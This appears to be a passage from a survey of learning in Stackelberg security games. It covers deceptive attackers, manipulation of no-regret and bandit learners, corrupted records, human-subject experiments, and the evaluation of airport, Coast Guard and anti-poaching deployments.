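The even split is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case over all targets. Gan and colleagues prove that whenever guards can stand at any target, the attacker has a best lie that leaves the defender playing a maximin strategy, which she could have computed without any data. When that strategy gives every target some cover and none full cover, one such lie is to behave as if he gained exactly what she loses. This lie is hard to spot because many defenders would expect an enemy to behave that way anyway.

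So in these games, the most the defender can lose to deception is what she hoped to gain by learning the attacker's preferences. She still gets her maximin value, because her best commitment against any preferences, real or pretended, is worth at least that much. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, call the tactic imitative deception and report significant losses for the defender in their experiments. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies how a follower in general leader-follower games can pick the best outcome for himself among all those he can deceive the leader into learning.

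### Making the lie unattractive

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a defender can sometimes remove an attacker's incentive to lie. In one example, the defender can patrol one of two conservation areas against a poacher whose type depends on black-market prices she can't observe. He is equally likely to be type A, who prizes the animals in area 1, or type B, who values both areas equally.

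| Payoff to | Area 1, patrolled / not | Area 2, patrolled / not |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 / −1 | 0.99 / −1 |
| Poacher of type A | −1 / 3 | −1 / 0.33 |
| Poacher of type B | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 |

The defender's best schedule against type A is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.5, and her best schedule against type B is an even split, which gives her 0. If she plays the best schedule for whichever type she thinks she has seen, a type A poacher imitates type B to raise his expected payoff from 0 to 1, and she gets 0 against both types.

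She fixes this by breaking a tie against herself. When the poacher appears to be of type B, she patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B strictly prefers area 2. This lowers her payoff against him by 0.005. But a type A who wants to pass for type B now has to hunt in area 2 as well, where his expected payoff is −0.33, so he does better by not pretending. Her average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2475.

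The same trick works in the guard's game. If the defender covers A half the time and B 49% of the time, an attacker who pretends to value them equally has to hit B and gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 he gets by being truthful. However, this only works if he keeps pretending, since he could instead act on his true values once and hit A for 1.5. Gan, Guo and colleagues rule this out because it would expose the manipulation. Exposure matters to a poacher who means to come back, but would hardly matter to someone planning a single large attack.

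In general games, a leader who ignores deception can lose almost all of her payoff. Suppose she gets 1 if both players choose action 1, a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ if both choose action 2, and nothing otherwise. Half of all followers always choose 1 and the others always choose 2, and every follower would rather she played 2. If she tries to match the type she observes, followers of the first type imitate the second, and she gets $\varepsilon$ every time. If she always played 1, she would average 0.5. Gan, Xu and colleagues also show that finding even an approximately best set of responses to the possible types is computationally hard. Deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower who convincingly pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation can get her to commit to cooperating, and both end up better off.

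### Working back from manipulated records

A defender often cannot tell her attackers apart. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen et al., 2020) models a group of poachers in which one deceiver controls some of the attacks. The others follow a quantal response model, attacking target $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_i}$, where $U_i$ is their expected payoff there. They choose at random when $\lambda=0$ and approach best responses as $\lambda$ grows. The defender fits a single $\lambda$ to all the attack records and plans her patrols around it.

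The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the $\lambda$ at which the poachers' average payoff in the model equals their average payoff in the records. A deceiver can therefore shift the learned $\lambda$ by changing the recorded average. Suppose the poachers expect a payoff of 1 at a good target and 0 at a poor one, and that the true $\lambda$ is 1, so that 73% of 50 honest attacks hit the good target. If the deceiver adds ten attacks on the poor target, the share falls to 61% and the defender learns $\lambda=0.44$. If he adds all ten to the good target instead, she learns $\lambda=1.24$.

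In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha reverse this reasoning to infer the other poachers' true $\lambda$ from the value the defender learned. Suppose the defender has fitted $\lambda=1$ to 60 attacks and knows that ten of them were the deceiver's. The other poachers' true $\lambda$ is 0.74 if he sent all ten to the good target and 1.97 if he sent them all to the poor one. Butler and colleagues narrow this range by assuming that he chose the manipulation that would benefit him most against an unsuspecting defender. For any guess at the true $\lambda$, the defender can then compute the value he would have made her learn. That value never falls as the guess rises, so she can use binary search to find both ends of the range that fits her data.

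The range may not narrow to a single value, because a deceiver who can make the defender learn the value he most prefers will do so, and many different true behaviours then produce the same records. The defender therefore chooses the strategy with the best worst-case outcome over the range (maximin), accounting for the deceiver's best response. When there are few attacks, chance also affects the records, so she repeats the search for many possible random draws and plans for the smallest range that contains all the ranges she finds.

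In simulations with five patrol schedules and 50 honest attacks on each, this method gave the defender a significantly higher payoff than ignoring the deception did, and gave the deceiver a lower one. The defender must know the poachers' payoffs and the deceiver's share of the attacks, and the deceiver must not expect the counter-measure. If he does, he might choose a different manipulation that puts the true value outside her range. The wider range of 0.74 to 1.97 seems safer, because it depends only on how many attacks he controls and not on his goal.

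These models have one learning phase followed by one planning phase. Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* describes later work on repeated games, in which a deceptive attacker still gained significantly over four and eight rounds.

### What an informed player can take from a no-regret learner

Instead of modelling the attacker, a defender could run a no-regret algorithm, but an attacker who knows the algorithm can then predict the defender's next move. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much a player with this knowledge can gain.

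Under a mild condition on the game, an opponent facing a no-regret learner can get at least his Stackelberg value, which is what he would get by publicly committing to a strategy first. He plays the same mixed strategy in every round, and the learner eventually settles on the best response to it. In the two-by-two game of the first section, a row player who plays b 51% of the time leads a no-regret opponent to settle on d and earns 2.49 without announcing her strategy. A defender who learns this way therefore gives the attacker the advantage of commitment, which security games were meant to give the defender.

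*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends this result to learners whose payoffs depend on private information. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that the result can fail with two or more learners, in which case the informed player may get a lower payoff.

The informed player can sometimes get more than his Stackelberg value by changing his strategy over time. The following game is close to the one in Deng and colleagues' proof. The informed player chooses the row, and his payoff is listed first.

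| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. He profits only when the learner plays Right against Bottom, but if he plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. Suppose he plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far.

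| Rounds | He plays | Learner plays | He gets per round | Learner gets per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |

By round 500, Middle has a total of −500 and will take the rest of the game to recover, so the learner moves from Left to Right. The informed player collects 900 in total. The learner ends with 0, the same as a player who had always chosen Right or always chosen Middle, so it has no external regret.

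Deng and colleagues prove that this strategy works against every algorithm that rarely plays an action whose total is clearly behind. Examples are EXP3 and the multiplicative weights family, which includes Randomized Weighted Majority.

### Swap regret

The learner in this game did make an avoidable mistake. In all 450 rounds in which it played Right, Middle would have earned 1 more. External regret misses this because it only considers playing Middle in every round, including the first 500. Swap regret allows the comparison to replace each action separately. If the learner plays $i_t$ in round $t$ and action $i$ would have earned $r_{i,t}$, its swap regret is

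$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. Here the best rule keeps Left and replaces Right with Middle, for a swap regret of 450.

A learner whose average swap regret goes to zero holds the informed player to his Stackelberg value. Let $\alpha^b$ be the informed player's mix of moves over all the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$. Low swap regret means that $b$ was close to a best response to $\alpha^b$, since otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by replacing it. The informed player could therefore have induced $b$ by committing to $\alpha^b$, so he earned at most about his Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same holds for every action the learner played, and so for the whole game.

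Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. In a zero-sum game, low external regret is enough protection, because it already guarantees the learner nearly the minimax value. It is also enough when the learner has only two actions, because it then implies low swap regret. Outside zero-sum games, low swap regret stops the informed player from getting more than his Stackelberg value, but he can still get that much.

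### Luring an optimistic learner

Some learners are easier to lead than others. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which learn from bandit feedback, favour actions that they have tried less often. In round $t$ they choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_j}},$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the average reward of action $j$ so far, $N_j$ is the number of times the learner has tried it and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a leader who first makes one action pay well and then switches to a strategy that serves himself.

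If an action has paid 0.9 for 100 rounds and now pays only 0.3, its average takes another 200 rounds to fall to 0.5. Without the bonus, a follower who remembers the alternative as worth 0.5 will therefore keep choosing the first action for those 200 rounds, whatever the alternative would pay now. The bonus works against the leader because it grows for the action the follower neglects and eventually makes him try it again.

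Kocabay and colleagues prove that the leader beats the Stackelberg value if the follower stays lured long enough for the leader to recover what it lost by luring them. Their simulations suggest that this condition is hard to meet. The deceptive leader did slightly better than an ordinary one in security games but worse in randomly generated matrix games. In a game built to satisfy the theorem, the deceptive leader gained about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds, provided it returned to the ordinary strategy once the follower had escaped. When the follower watched for sudden changes in reward, it escaped after three rounds, and the leader ended up about 500 worse off. Switching to EXP3 did not protect the follower, since the leader gained even more against it on average, though with high variance.

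Kocabay and colleagues also assume that the leader knows both players' payoffs and can see the follower's running averages. Without such knowledge, a player facing some no-regret algorithms may need a number of rounds exponential in the number of her actions just to find a strategy close to the Stackelberg one, according to an earlier result cited by Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*. They show that an accurate enough simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number in a large class of games.

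Predictions that may be wrong are much harder to use. Handina and colleagues prove that a player with a forecast of the learner's payoffs cannot, in general, guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value when the forecast is good and low regret when it is bad. The two-by-two game shows why. If the row player follows an accurate forecast, she mixes a and b evenly and earns 2.5 per round against d. Always playing a against the same moves would have earned 3, so following even a perfect forecast gives her an external regret of 0.5 per round. To get both guarantees, she would have to detect in time whether the forecast was accurate.

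### Delaying the reaction

An attacker gains from lying only if he values the later benefits enough. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) base a defence on this in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. Suppose the attacker values a payoff $s$ rounds from now at $\gamma^s$ times the same payoff today, for some $\gamma$ below 1. He might do this because he has a $1-\gamma$ chance of getting caught or giving up in each round.

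Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the defender waits $D$ rounds before she reacts to any attack. A lie today then changes nothing for the attacker until $D$ rounds later. Even if it raised his payoff from 0 to 1 in every round after that, its value to him today would be at most

$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\gamma^{D+2}+\cdots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

He will therefore never give up more than this in order to mislead her. To keep the amount below some small $\varepsilon$, a delay of

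$$D=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}$$

is enough. The table shows the delay for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| $\gamma$ | Rounds the attacker expects to stay | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 |

The bound allows for the most profitable lie possible, so a shorter delay may be enough to deter actual lies. In the guard's game, with the attacker's payoffs divided by 3 to fit the scale, hitting B when the guard covers A 60% of the time lowers his payoff by 0.2. If that one lie were enough to make the defender split her guard evenly for good, he would gain an extra 0.25 in every later round. The lie becomes unprofitable with a delay of 24 rounds when $\gamma=0.9$ and 481 rounds when $\gamma=0.99$.

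No delay, however long, stops the attacker from telling lies that barely reduce his payoff. When the guard covers A 74% of the time, the attacker is almost indifferent between the targets, so he loses almost nothing by answering falsely. The defender therefore needs a search method that tolerates wrong answers near the switching points, unlike the plain binary search in an earlier section.

Clinch, an algorithm by Haghtalab and colleagues, uses the fact that the defender's best schedule also minimizes the attacker's best payoff. The target he attacks is the most attractive one under the current schedule, or nearly so, which means the best schedule must cover it at least about as much as the current one does. The defender therefore raises her lower limit for that target to its current coverage, minus a margin for lies that reduce his payoff by up to $\varepsilon$. She then tries a schedule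 in the middle of those still possible. With $n$ targets, she needs a number of trials roughly proportional to $n$, compared with $n^3$ for the best earlier method.

She also doesn't waste the waiting time. After each trial, she plays the best schedule she has found so far until the delay is over. Over $T$ rounds, her regret is then of order

$$n\left(\ln T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

without constants and some logarithms. For ten targets, a million rounds and $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 0.001 per round. If she doesn't know $\gamma$, she can run several copies of the search with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and discard the conclusions of the faster copies when they contradict the slower ones.

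### An attacker with unlimited patience

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. In the guard's game, an attacker who doesn't discount at all loses 0.2 once by lying and gains 0.25 in every round after the defender reacts. One round's gain exceeds the loss, so the defender would have to ignore him until the game was over.

The argument can fail even for an impatient attacker if he has little to lose in the present. The inequality compares a future gain with a loss today, and an attacker preparing one large attack may not care about the small ones he uses to mislead the defender. Delay therefore works better against poaching and theft, where each attack brings in money, than against terrorism.

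As the poaching example shows, a defender can sometimes learn from an attacker, however patient he is, by committing to responses that make honesty his best choice. If she can't find such responses, she can still guarantee herself her maximin value.

### Corrupted records

An attacker may also tamper with the records, as the thief with the muddy footprints did in the first section. The model of Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme limits the total amount of such corruption to a budget $C$. Someone who slips false documents into a language model's training data has a similar budget. With this limit, we no longer need to assume that the attacker is impatient, because patience doesn't help once the budget is used up.

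An opponent who can falsify only a few records can do a lot of damage to a learner that doesn't guard against tampering. Suppose that a defender has a million rounds and two patrol routes, and that she catches somebody 60% of the time on route 1 and 50% of the time on route 2. She tries each route 1,382 times, then uses the one with more catches for the remaining rounds. If nobody tampers with the records, her chance of choosing the wrong route is at most one in a million, and she makes about 138 fewer catches during the trials than if she had used only route 1.

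The defender should record about 829 catches on route 1 and 691 on route 2. If the attacker erases 276 of the catches on route 1, her count for that route drops to 553. She then patrols route 2 for the rest of the game and misses about 100,000 catches, although the attacker falsified fewer than 0.03% of all rounds.

Random errors do far less harm. If one record in ten is wrong by chance, the trials again contain about 276 false entries, but these affect both routes. The recorded rates become 58% and 50%, and her chance of choosing wrongly is still below one in 7,000. She could restore her original confidence with about 56% more trials.

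In a game of $T$ rounds, a learner generally needs about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ trials of each action to detect a difference of $\Delta$ between them, and an attacker needs to change the average by about $2\Delta$ to reverse the result reliably. The attacker must therefore change the rewards by about $2\ln T/\Delta$ in total, which grows only logarithmically with $T$, while the damage grows in proportion to $T$. Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who can change UCB's rewards can also make it choose his preferred action almost all the time, with a total change that grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

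If the defender knows $C$, she can protect herself by testing longer. With $n$ trials of each route, the attacker can shift the difference between the averages by at most $C/n$. If $n$ is at least $2C/\Delta$, at least half of the true difference remains, and $4\ln T/\Delta^2$ trials are enough to detect that half. Each trial of the worse route adds $\Delta$ to her regret, so her regret is about the larger of $2C$ and $4\ln T/\Delta$.

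EXP3 offers some protection even when the learner doesn't know $C$. Its guarantee holds for whatever rewards the learner records. False records can change the comparison with the best action, which adds at most $2C$ to the bound. The table compares the three methods in the example.

| Method | Regret with honest records | Regret with 276 false records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,382 trials of each route | 138 | about 100,000 |
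| 5,530 trials of each route | 553 | 553 |
| EXP3 (upper bound) | 3,097 | 3,649 |

Lykouris and colleagues wanted regret almost as low as the best algorithms achieve on uncorrupted data, without having to know the amount of corruption $C$. Their method runs several copies of a learner at different speeds. A copy that acts in a random 1 in 64 rounds encounters about 1/64 of the corruption, so copies that are slow enough encounter almost none. When a slow copy rejects an action, all the faster copies drop it too.

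The regret of this method grows in proportion to $C$, and any algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest data provably has growth of this kind. The method's regret bound multiplies $C$ by logarithmic factors and by a factor that reflects how hard the actions are to tell apart. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* improves the bound by moving the corruption into a separate term, roughly $C$ times the number of actions.

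These results help most when falsifying a record is difficult or risky, so that $C$ stays small as the game goes on. If an attacker can falsify one record in a hundred indefinitely, $C$ reaches 10,000 after a million rounds and keeps growing. The defender's extra regret of up to $2C$ is then up to 0.02 per round, however long the game lasts.

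## Laboratory games and field deployments with human attackers

A defender who plans around a predicted attacker needs to know how real attackers choose. Researchers have studied this by paying volunteers to play the attacker. In one common design, loosely based on Los Angeles airport, the participant chooses which of eight gates to attack, and three guards protect them. Before choosing, the participant sees each gate's reward for getting in, its penalty for meeting a guard and the probability that a guard is there. The participant then earns money based on the outcome. The researchers set these probabilities by several methods and compare how well the defender does under each.

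### How people choose targets

Participants do not reliably pick the best gate. The quantal response model, used for the poachers in the previous section, allows for this. It assumes that an attacker is more likely to choose better targets, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly he favours them.

The example of the defender with one guard and targets worth 10 and 4 shows why such a model is useful. Her minimax schedule loses 2.86 on average whatever the attacker does, so his mistakes don't change her average loss. To lose less, she has to predict his mistakes and choose a schedule that takes advantage of them.

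| Attacker she plans for | Share of nights at A | Loss if she is right | Loss if he best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.1$ (very erratic) | 1.00 | 2.39 | 4.00 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.78 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

With $\lambda=0.5$ the defender gains about 0.09 if the model is right and loses an extra 0.26 if the attacker is rational. She can often gain more outside zero-sum games, because the Stackelberg schedule relies on the attacker breaking ties in her favour, and a person who errs even slightly may well pick another target.

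The subjective-utility variant of the model drops the assumption that people work out expected payoffs. Sinha and colleagues give its standard form as

$$q_i\propto e^{w_1x_i+w_2R_i+w_3P_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of an attack on target $i$, $x_i$ its coverage, $R_i$ the reward, $P_i$ the penalty, and the weights come from data. Suppose A offers 10 with coverage 0.5 and B offers 4 with coverage 0.2, and getting caught costs nothing. The expected payoffs are 5 and 3.2, so the ordinary model predicts more attacks on A. With weights of −10 on coverage and 0.4 on reward, the variant instead sends 65% of attacks to B, because guards put this attacker off more than the arithmetic warrants.

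### Do behavioural models beat cautious schedules?

In an experiment published in 2010, James Pita and colleagues compared six ways of scheduling guards. 218 people played 2,960 games as attackers, under four conditions that varied how much they could observe. The best-performing method allowed for attackers making small mistakes and tending to assume, when they had little evidence, that the guards covered every target equally. It earned the defender significantly more than a maximin schedule, an even split of coverage or a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

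In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues then tested schedules based on quantal response and on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains. The new methods outperformed the previous leading one.

The next challenge came from MATCH, a method that does not model people. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, limit how much the attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender. If he gives up an amount $\delta$ by choosing a worse target, her result may fall short of what she planned for by at most $\beta\delta$. With $\beta=1$, an error that lowers his payoff by 0.5 leaves her at most 0.5 below her planned result. MATCH beat the leading behavioural algorithm of the time, even when that algorithm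 had plenty of data.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* reversed the result in an experiment where 547 participants played 11,102 games. Schedules built on the subjective-utility variant significantly outperformed MATCH. The researchers also recruited security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than the online workers. Against the experts, the subjective-utility schedules still beat a schedule that assumed perfect rationality, but their advantage over MATCH was smaller.

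Behavioural models have beaten maximin schedules and other cautious methods on average, against people who played for small sums and saw the odds on a screen. These results are decent evidence about how people choose, but they don't give the behavioural schedules the maximin guarantee. The result with the experts suggests that the advantage shrinks as attackers become more competent. MATCH isn't a maximin schedule either, because it needs to know the attacker's payoffs.

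### When participants come back

Most of these experiments treated each game as separate. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues asked participants to return over several weeks to play repeated rounds of a wildlife poaching game. After each round, the defender refitted a behavioural model and updated the schedule before participants attacked again.

Kar and colleagues found that existing models produced poor results for the defender, for three reasons. First, the models ignored how participants adapted to their own past successes and failures. Second, the models assumed that participants judged the probability of capture accurately, whereas participants tended to underrate small probabilities and overrate large ones. Third, *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* argues that the schedules in early rounds had exposed participants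 to only some combinations of reward, penalty and coverage, so the model's predictions for the rest were guesses. More attacks against the same schedules would not have helped, for the reason Sinha and colleagues gave in their theory of learning from old records.

In their own model, SHARP, an attacker who succeeds at one target becomes more likely to attack similar ones, and one who fails becomes less likely to. SHARP also gives less weight to what it has learned when participants have seen little of the range of possible targets. The defender scored higher with SHARP than with rival models, most clearly in the early rounds. The researchers later repeated the comparison with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did well. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015) likewise found that a model of street crime predicted people's behavior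 better when it accounted for their past successes and failures.

These participants adapted only by reacting to what had happened to them. They had little reason to attack a poor target in week one to mislead the defender in week four, so the experiments offer little evidence about the patient, deceptive attackers described in the previous section.

### Airports, flights and harbours

The best-known deployments began in 2007 at Los Angeles airport, where ARMOR randomised the airport police's checkpoints and canine patrols. CREATE, a University of Southern California research centre that developed the software, also lists two related systems: IRIS, which assigned federal air marshals to international flights, and PROTECT, which scheduled Coast Guard patrols in ports.

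None of the three could learn much from attacks, because there were hardly any. Klíma and colleagues note that the designers built these models mostly from expert judgement because attacks were rare, opponents were sophisticated and the stakes were very high. The payoffs at each terminal, flight or pier were therefore estimates, never confirmed or corrected with data from later attacks.

At the airport, the visible results were the schedules, the staff needed to run them and the seizures of drugs and weapons. Seizures can at least be measured, but catching a drug courier at a random checkpoint doesn't show how well the software works against terrorists, the attackers it was designed to stop.

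The air marshals have a much harder problem of scale. *Aviation Security* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number of flights by American carriers at about 29,000 a day. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service based its deployments only partly on assessed risk. It recommended that the service give risk more weight when dividing marshals between international and domestic flights, and document why it chose particular international destinations. Both choices come before the randomised schedule, so a program can randomise well within the flights it receives and still leave the larger allocation unexamined. Congress later ordered, by statute (reproduced by CustomsMobile), an independent study to validate the risk analysis behind the deployments.

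PROTECT, which the Coast Guard first used in Boston, assumed a quantal response attacker instead of a perfectly rational one, so the laboratory work directly affected a deployment. Its inputs included risk values that Coast Guard staff assigned to sites in the port. Defense Media Network quotes the head of a Purdue University team as saying that its analysis of past patrols clearly identified patterns. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, PROTECT's schedules eliminated such patterns and sent more patrols to high-value sites. A team of mock attackers studied the patrols before and after the change and gave a favourable assessment.

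Observers who could previously predict the next patrol no longer could, an improvement the Coast Guard could check without waiting for an attack. Lower predictability alone did not show how much safer the port had become. GAO reported that the Coast Guard measured how much it reduced risk but had trouble using the measure to inform its decisions.

It is unclear which of the three systems are still in use. The latest dated evidence for Los Angeles covers use up to 2017, including a commercial version from 2014 onwards. The Coast Guard's statement that Boston "continues using" PROTECT dates from 2012 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the present. CREATE's *Transitioned Projects* describes several agencies as "now using" customised versions of ARMOR, but the page is undated and is the developer's own account.

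### The hundred million dollars

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the United States government over $100 million. They cite two benefit-cost studies, including Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*. The later summary by von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, gives figures for all three systems.

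| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Main benefit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air marshals (IRIS) | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | Apparently the value of added security |
| Coast Guard (PROTECT) | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | Lower vulnerability |
| Los Angeles airport (ARMOR) | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | Fewer patrol teams |

Nearly 90% of the total of about $594 million comes from the air marshals. Without them the total is $64.5 million, so "over $100 million" holds only if they are included.

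Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, shows how the analysts arrived at the airport's share. Before ARMOR, they assumed, the work took four teams, at $5.39 million a year in regular pay. With ARMOR it took two. Allowing for a quarter of the work at overtime rates, halving the teams saves $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000, for an annual benefit of $3.18 million and a ten-year total of $31.8 million. (One entry looks wrong. Fifteen extra drug seizures at $1,000 each would come to $15,000, but the calculation uses $130,000. The difference is about $1.2 million over the decade.)

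More than 95% of the benefit therefore depends on the claim that two teams with random schedules protect the airport as well as four did before. The analysts classify this as a cost saving at the same level of risk, but nobody could measure the risk before or after. If it took three teams to match the old level of protection, the ten-year benefit would fall to $16.6 million. Maya's sensitivity chart varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of a seizure, but not the number of teams.

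The Coast Guard figure is the value assigned to reduced vulnerability rather than a budget saving, and it covers six years of past use plus four years of expected use.

The argument needs a further assumption for the air marshals. Farrow and von Winterfeldt write that, "given the rationality assumption", they can value a relative increase in security without knowing its absolute level. The idea seems to be that if an agency spends sensibly, its budget shows how much it values security. Suppose an agency spends $1.2 billion a year and the last dollar buys just a dollar's worth of security. If software makes its work 1% more effective, that improvement is worth roughly $12 million a year, whatever the chance of a hijacking.

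That works only if the budget was sensible. Stewart and Mueller, in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, find that the air marshals are worth their cost only if they stop more than two attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded. They consider cutting the service's funding by 75%, to $300 million a year, and spending a little more on secondary cockpit barriers and armed pilots. If they are right, the budget greatly overstates the value of the service, so a percentage of that budget also overstates the value of the software.

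CREATE evaluated the three systems it had developed, although von Winterfeldt and colleagues report favourable peer reviews. They also describe estimating the baseline as difficult and essential. Benefits exceeded costs in all 25 products they selected, which may reflect the selection as much as the research.

The three systems were cheap, so they could easily have been worth the money even if the estimates are far too high. But most of the $100 million is a modelled value of security. Around $30 million represents lower spending. That figure depends on the two-for-four assumption, and much of the savings would have gone to the airport's local police force instead of the federal government.

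### Snares

Wildlife patrols have much better data than airports because poachers strike often. But rangers record only the snares they find where they walk, and they miss many even there. A blank record can mean that there was no snare or that rangers missed one.

The distance rangers walk helps to tell areas without snares from areas where they missed one. Suppose one area in ten contains a snare, and a ranger has a 20% chance of finding it per kilometre walked there. If the ranger finds nothing in the first kilometre, the chance that the area has a snare falls only from 10% to 8.2%. After ten kilometres without a find, it is 1.2%, if each kilometre gives an independent chance. A learning program that gives both blank records equal weight will fail to separate neglected areas from safe ones. In 2018, Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues developed a method that gives blank records more weight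 where rangers had put in more effort, and reported that it improved prediction by up to 34% on Ugandan data.

In a 2017 study, Debarun Kar and colleagues compared 41 models on two years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, and found that combinations of decision trees predicted attacks better than quantal response models. A decision tree sorts areas by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a road is near, and makes no assumption about what the poacher is trying to maximise. Rangers then tested the predictions for a month and found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers had not yet set.

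The results from that month were encouraging, but there was no proper comparison group, and rangers might have found as much elsewhere. Gholami and colleagues then ran a five-month controlled test, also published in 2017, in which rangers covered over 450 square kilometres of the same protected area. They sent rangers both to areas where the model predicted many snares and to areas where it predicted few. Rangers found more snares and snared animals in the areas where the model predicted many, which would not have happened if they were equally likely to find them anywhere.

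In 2020 Lily Xu and colleagues reported further field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Poaching records contain up to 200 blanks for every find, so a program could be right more than 99% of the time by always predicting no snares. Their model estimated both the risk of poaching and the uncertainty of its predictions. The researchers calculated from historical data that patrols planned with this uncertainty in mind would detect about 30% more snares on average. In the field tests, rangers again found more poaching in areas that the model had ranked as riskier.

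These tests are the strongest field evidence in this area, but they compare places rather than ways of patrolling. They show that the model can predict where snares are, but not that parks using it lose fewer animals than parks relying on rangers' own judgement. Xu and colleagues described plans to bring the system to 800 parks through SMART, a program that many parks already use to record patrols, but those plans aren't evidence of how many parks act on its predictions.

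### Searching known and unknown areas

Relying on a good predictive model can also limit what rangers learn. If they always patrol the known hotspots, they collect more records there and none from places where poaching may have started since. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu et al., 2021) treats this as a bandit problem in which rangers choose how much effort to put into each area.

Their algorithm, LIZARD, gives each combination of area and effort an optimistic score that includes a bonus for uncertainty, much like the UCB algorithms of the previous section. Suppose patrols of a certain length have found snares 30% of the time over 100 visits to area 1, and 10% of the time over four visits to area 2. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so if it is 0.10 for area 1, it is 0.50 for area 2. The scores are then 0.40 and 0.60, and an ordinary bandit algorithm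 would send the rangers to area 2.

LIZARD also assumes that similar areas have similar amounts of poaching. Suppose area 3 has similar terrain to area 2, and area 3's score is 0.15 after many visits. If the success rates in the two areas can differ by at most 0.10, area 2's score cannot plausibly be above 0.25. LIZARD lowers it to 0.25 and sends the rangers to area 1. It makes the same kind of inference between patrols of slightly different lengths in one area, then divides the available hours to maximize the total score.

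This greatly speeds up learning in a large park, because each patrol also gives information about places nobody visited. It is particularly useful at the start, when an ordinary bandit algorithm would spend months exploring while poachers killed animals. Xu and colleagues prove that average regret still goes to zero, and LIZARD did better than the alternatives in simulations built from the Cambodian records.

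However, the proof uses the random-reward model rather than the adversarial one, assuming that the chance of finding a snare for a given area and effort stays the same over time. A poacher who moves whenever he loses his snares violates this assumption, and the algorithm adapts slowly because of its long record of success in his old area. EXP3 would keep its external-regret guarantee against him, but it learns more slowly. The faster guarantee therefore suits poachers whose habits change slowly compared with the patrol schedule.

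### Rare attacks and missing comparisons

A defender learns almost nothing from counting attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 50 years on average, and a new schedule cuts that rate in half. The chance of ten years without an attack is 82% under the old schedule and 90% under the new one, so ten such years are very weak evidence of which rate the airport faces. Under the old rate, the chance of seeing no attacks falls below 5% only after about 150 years.

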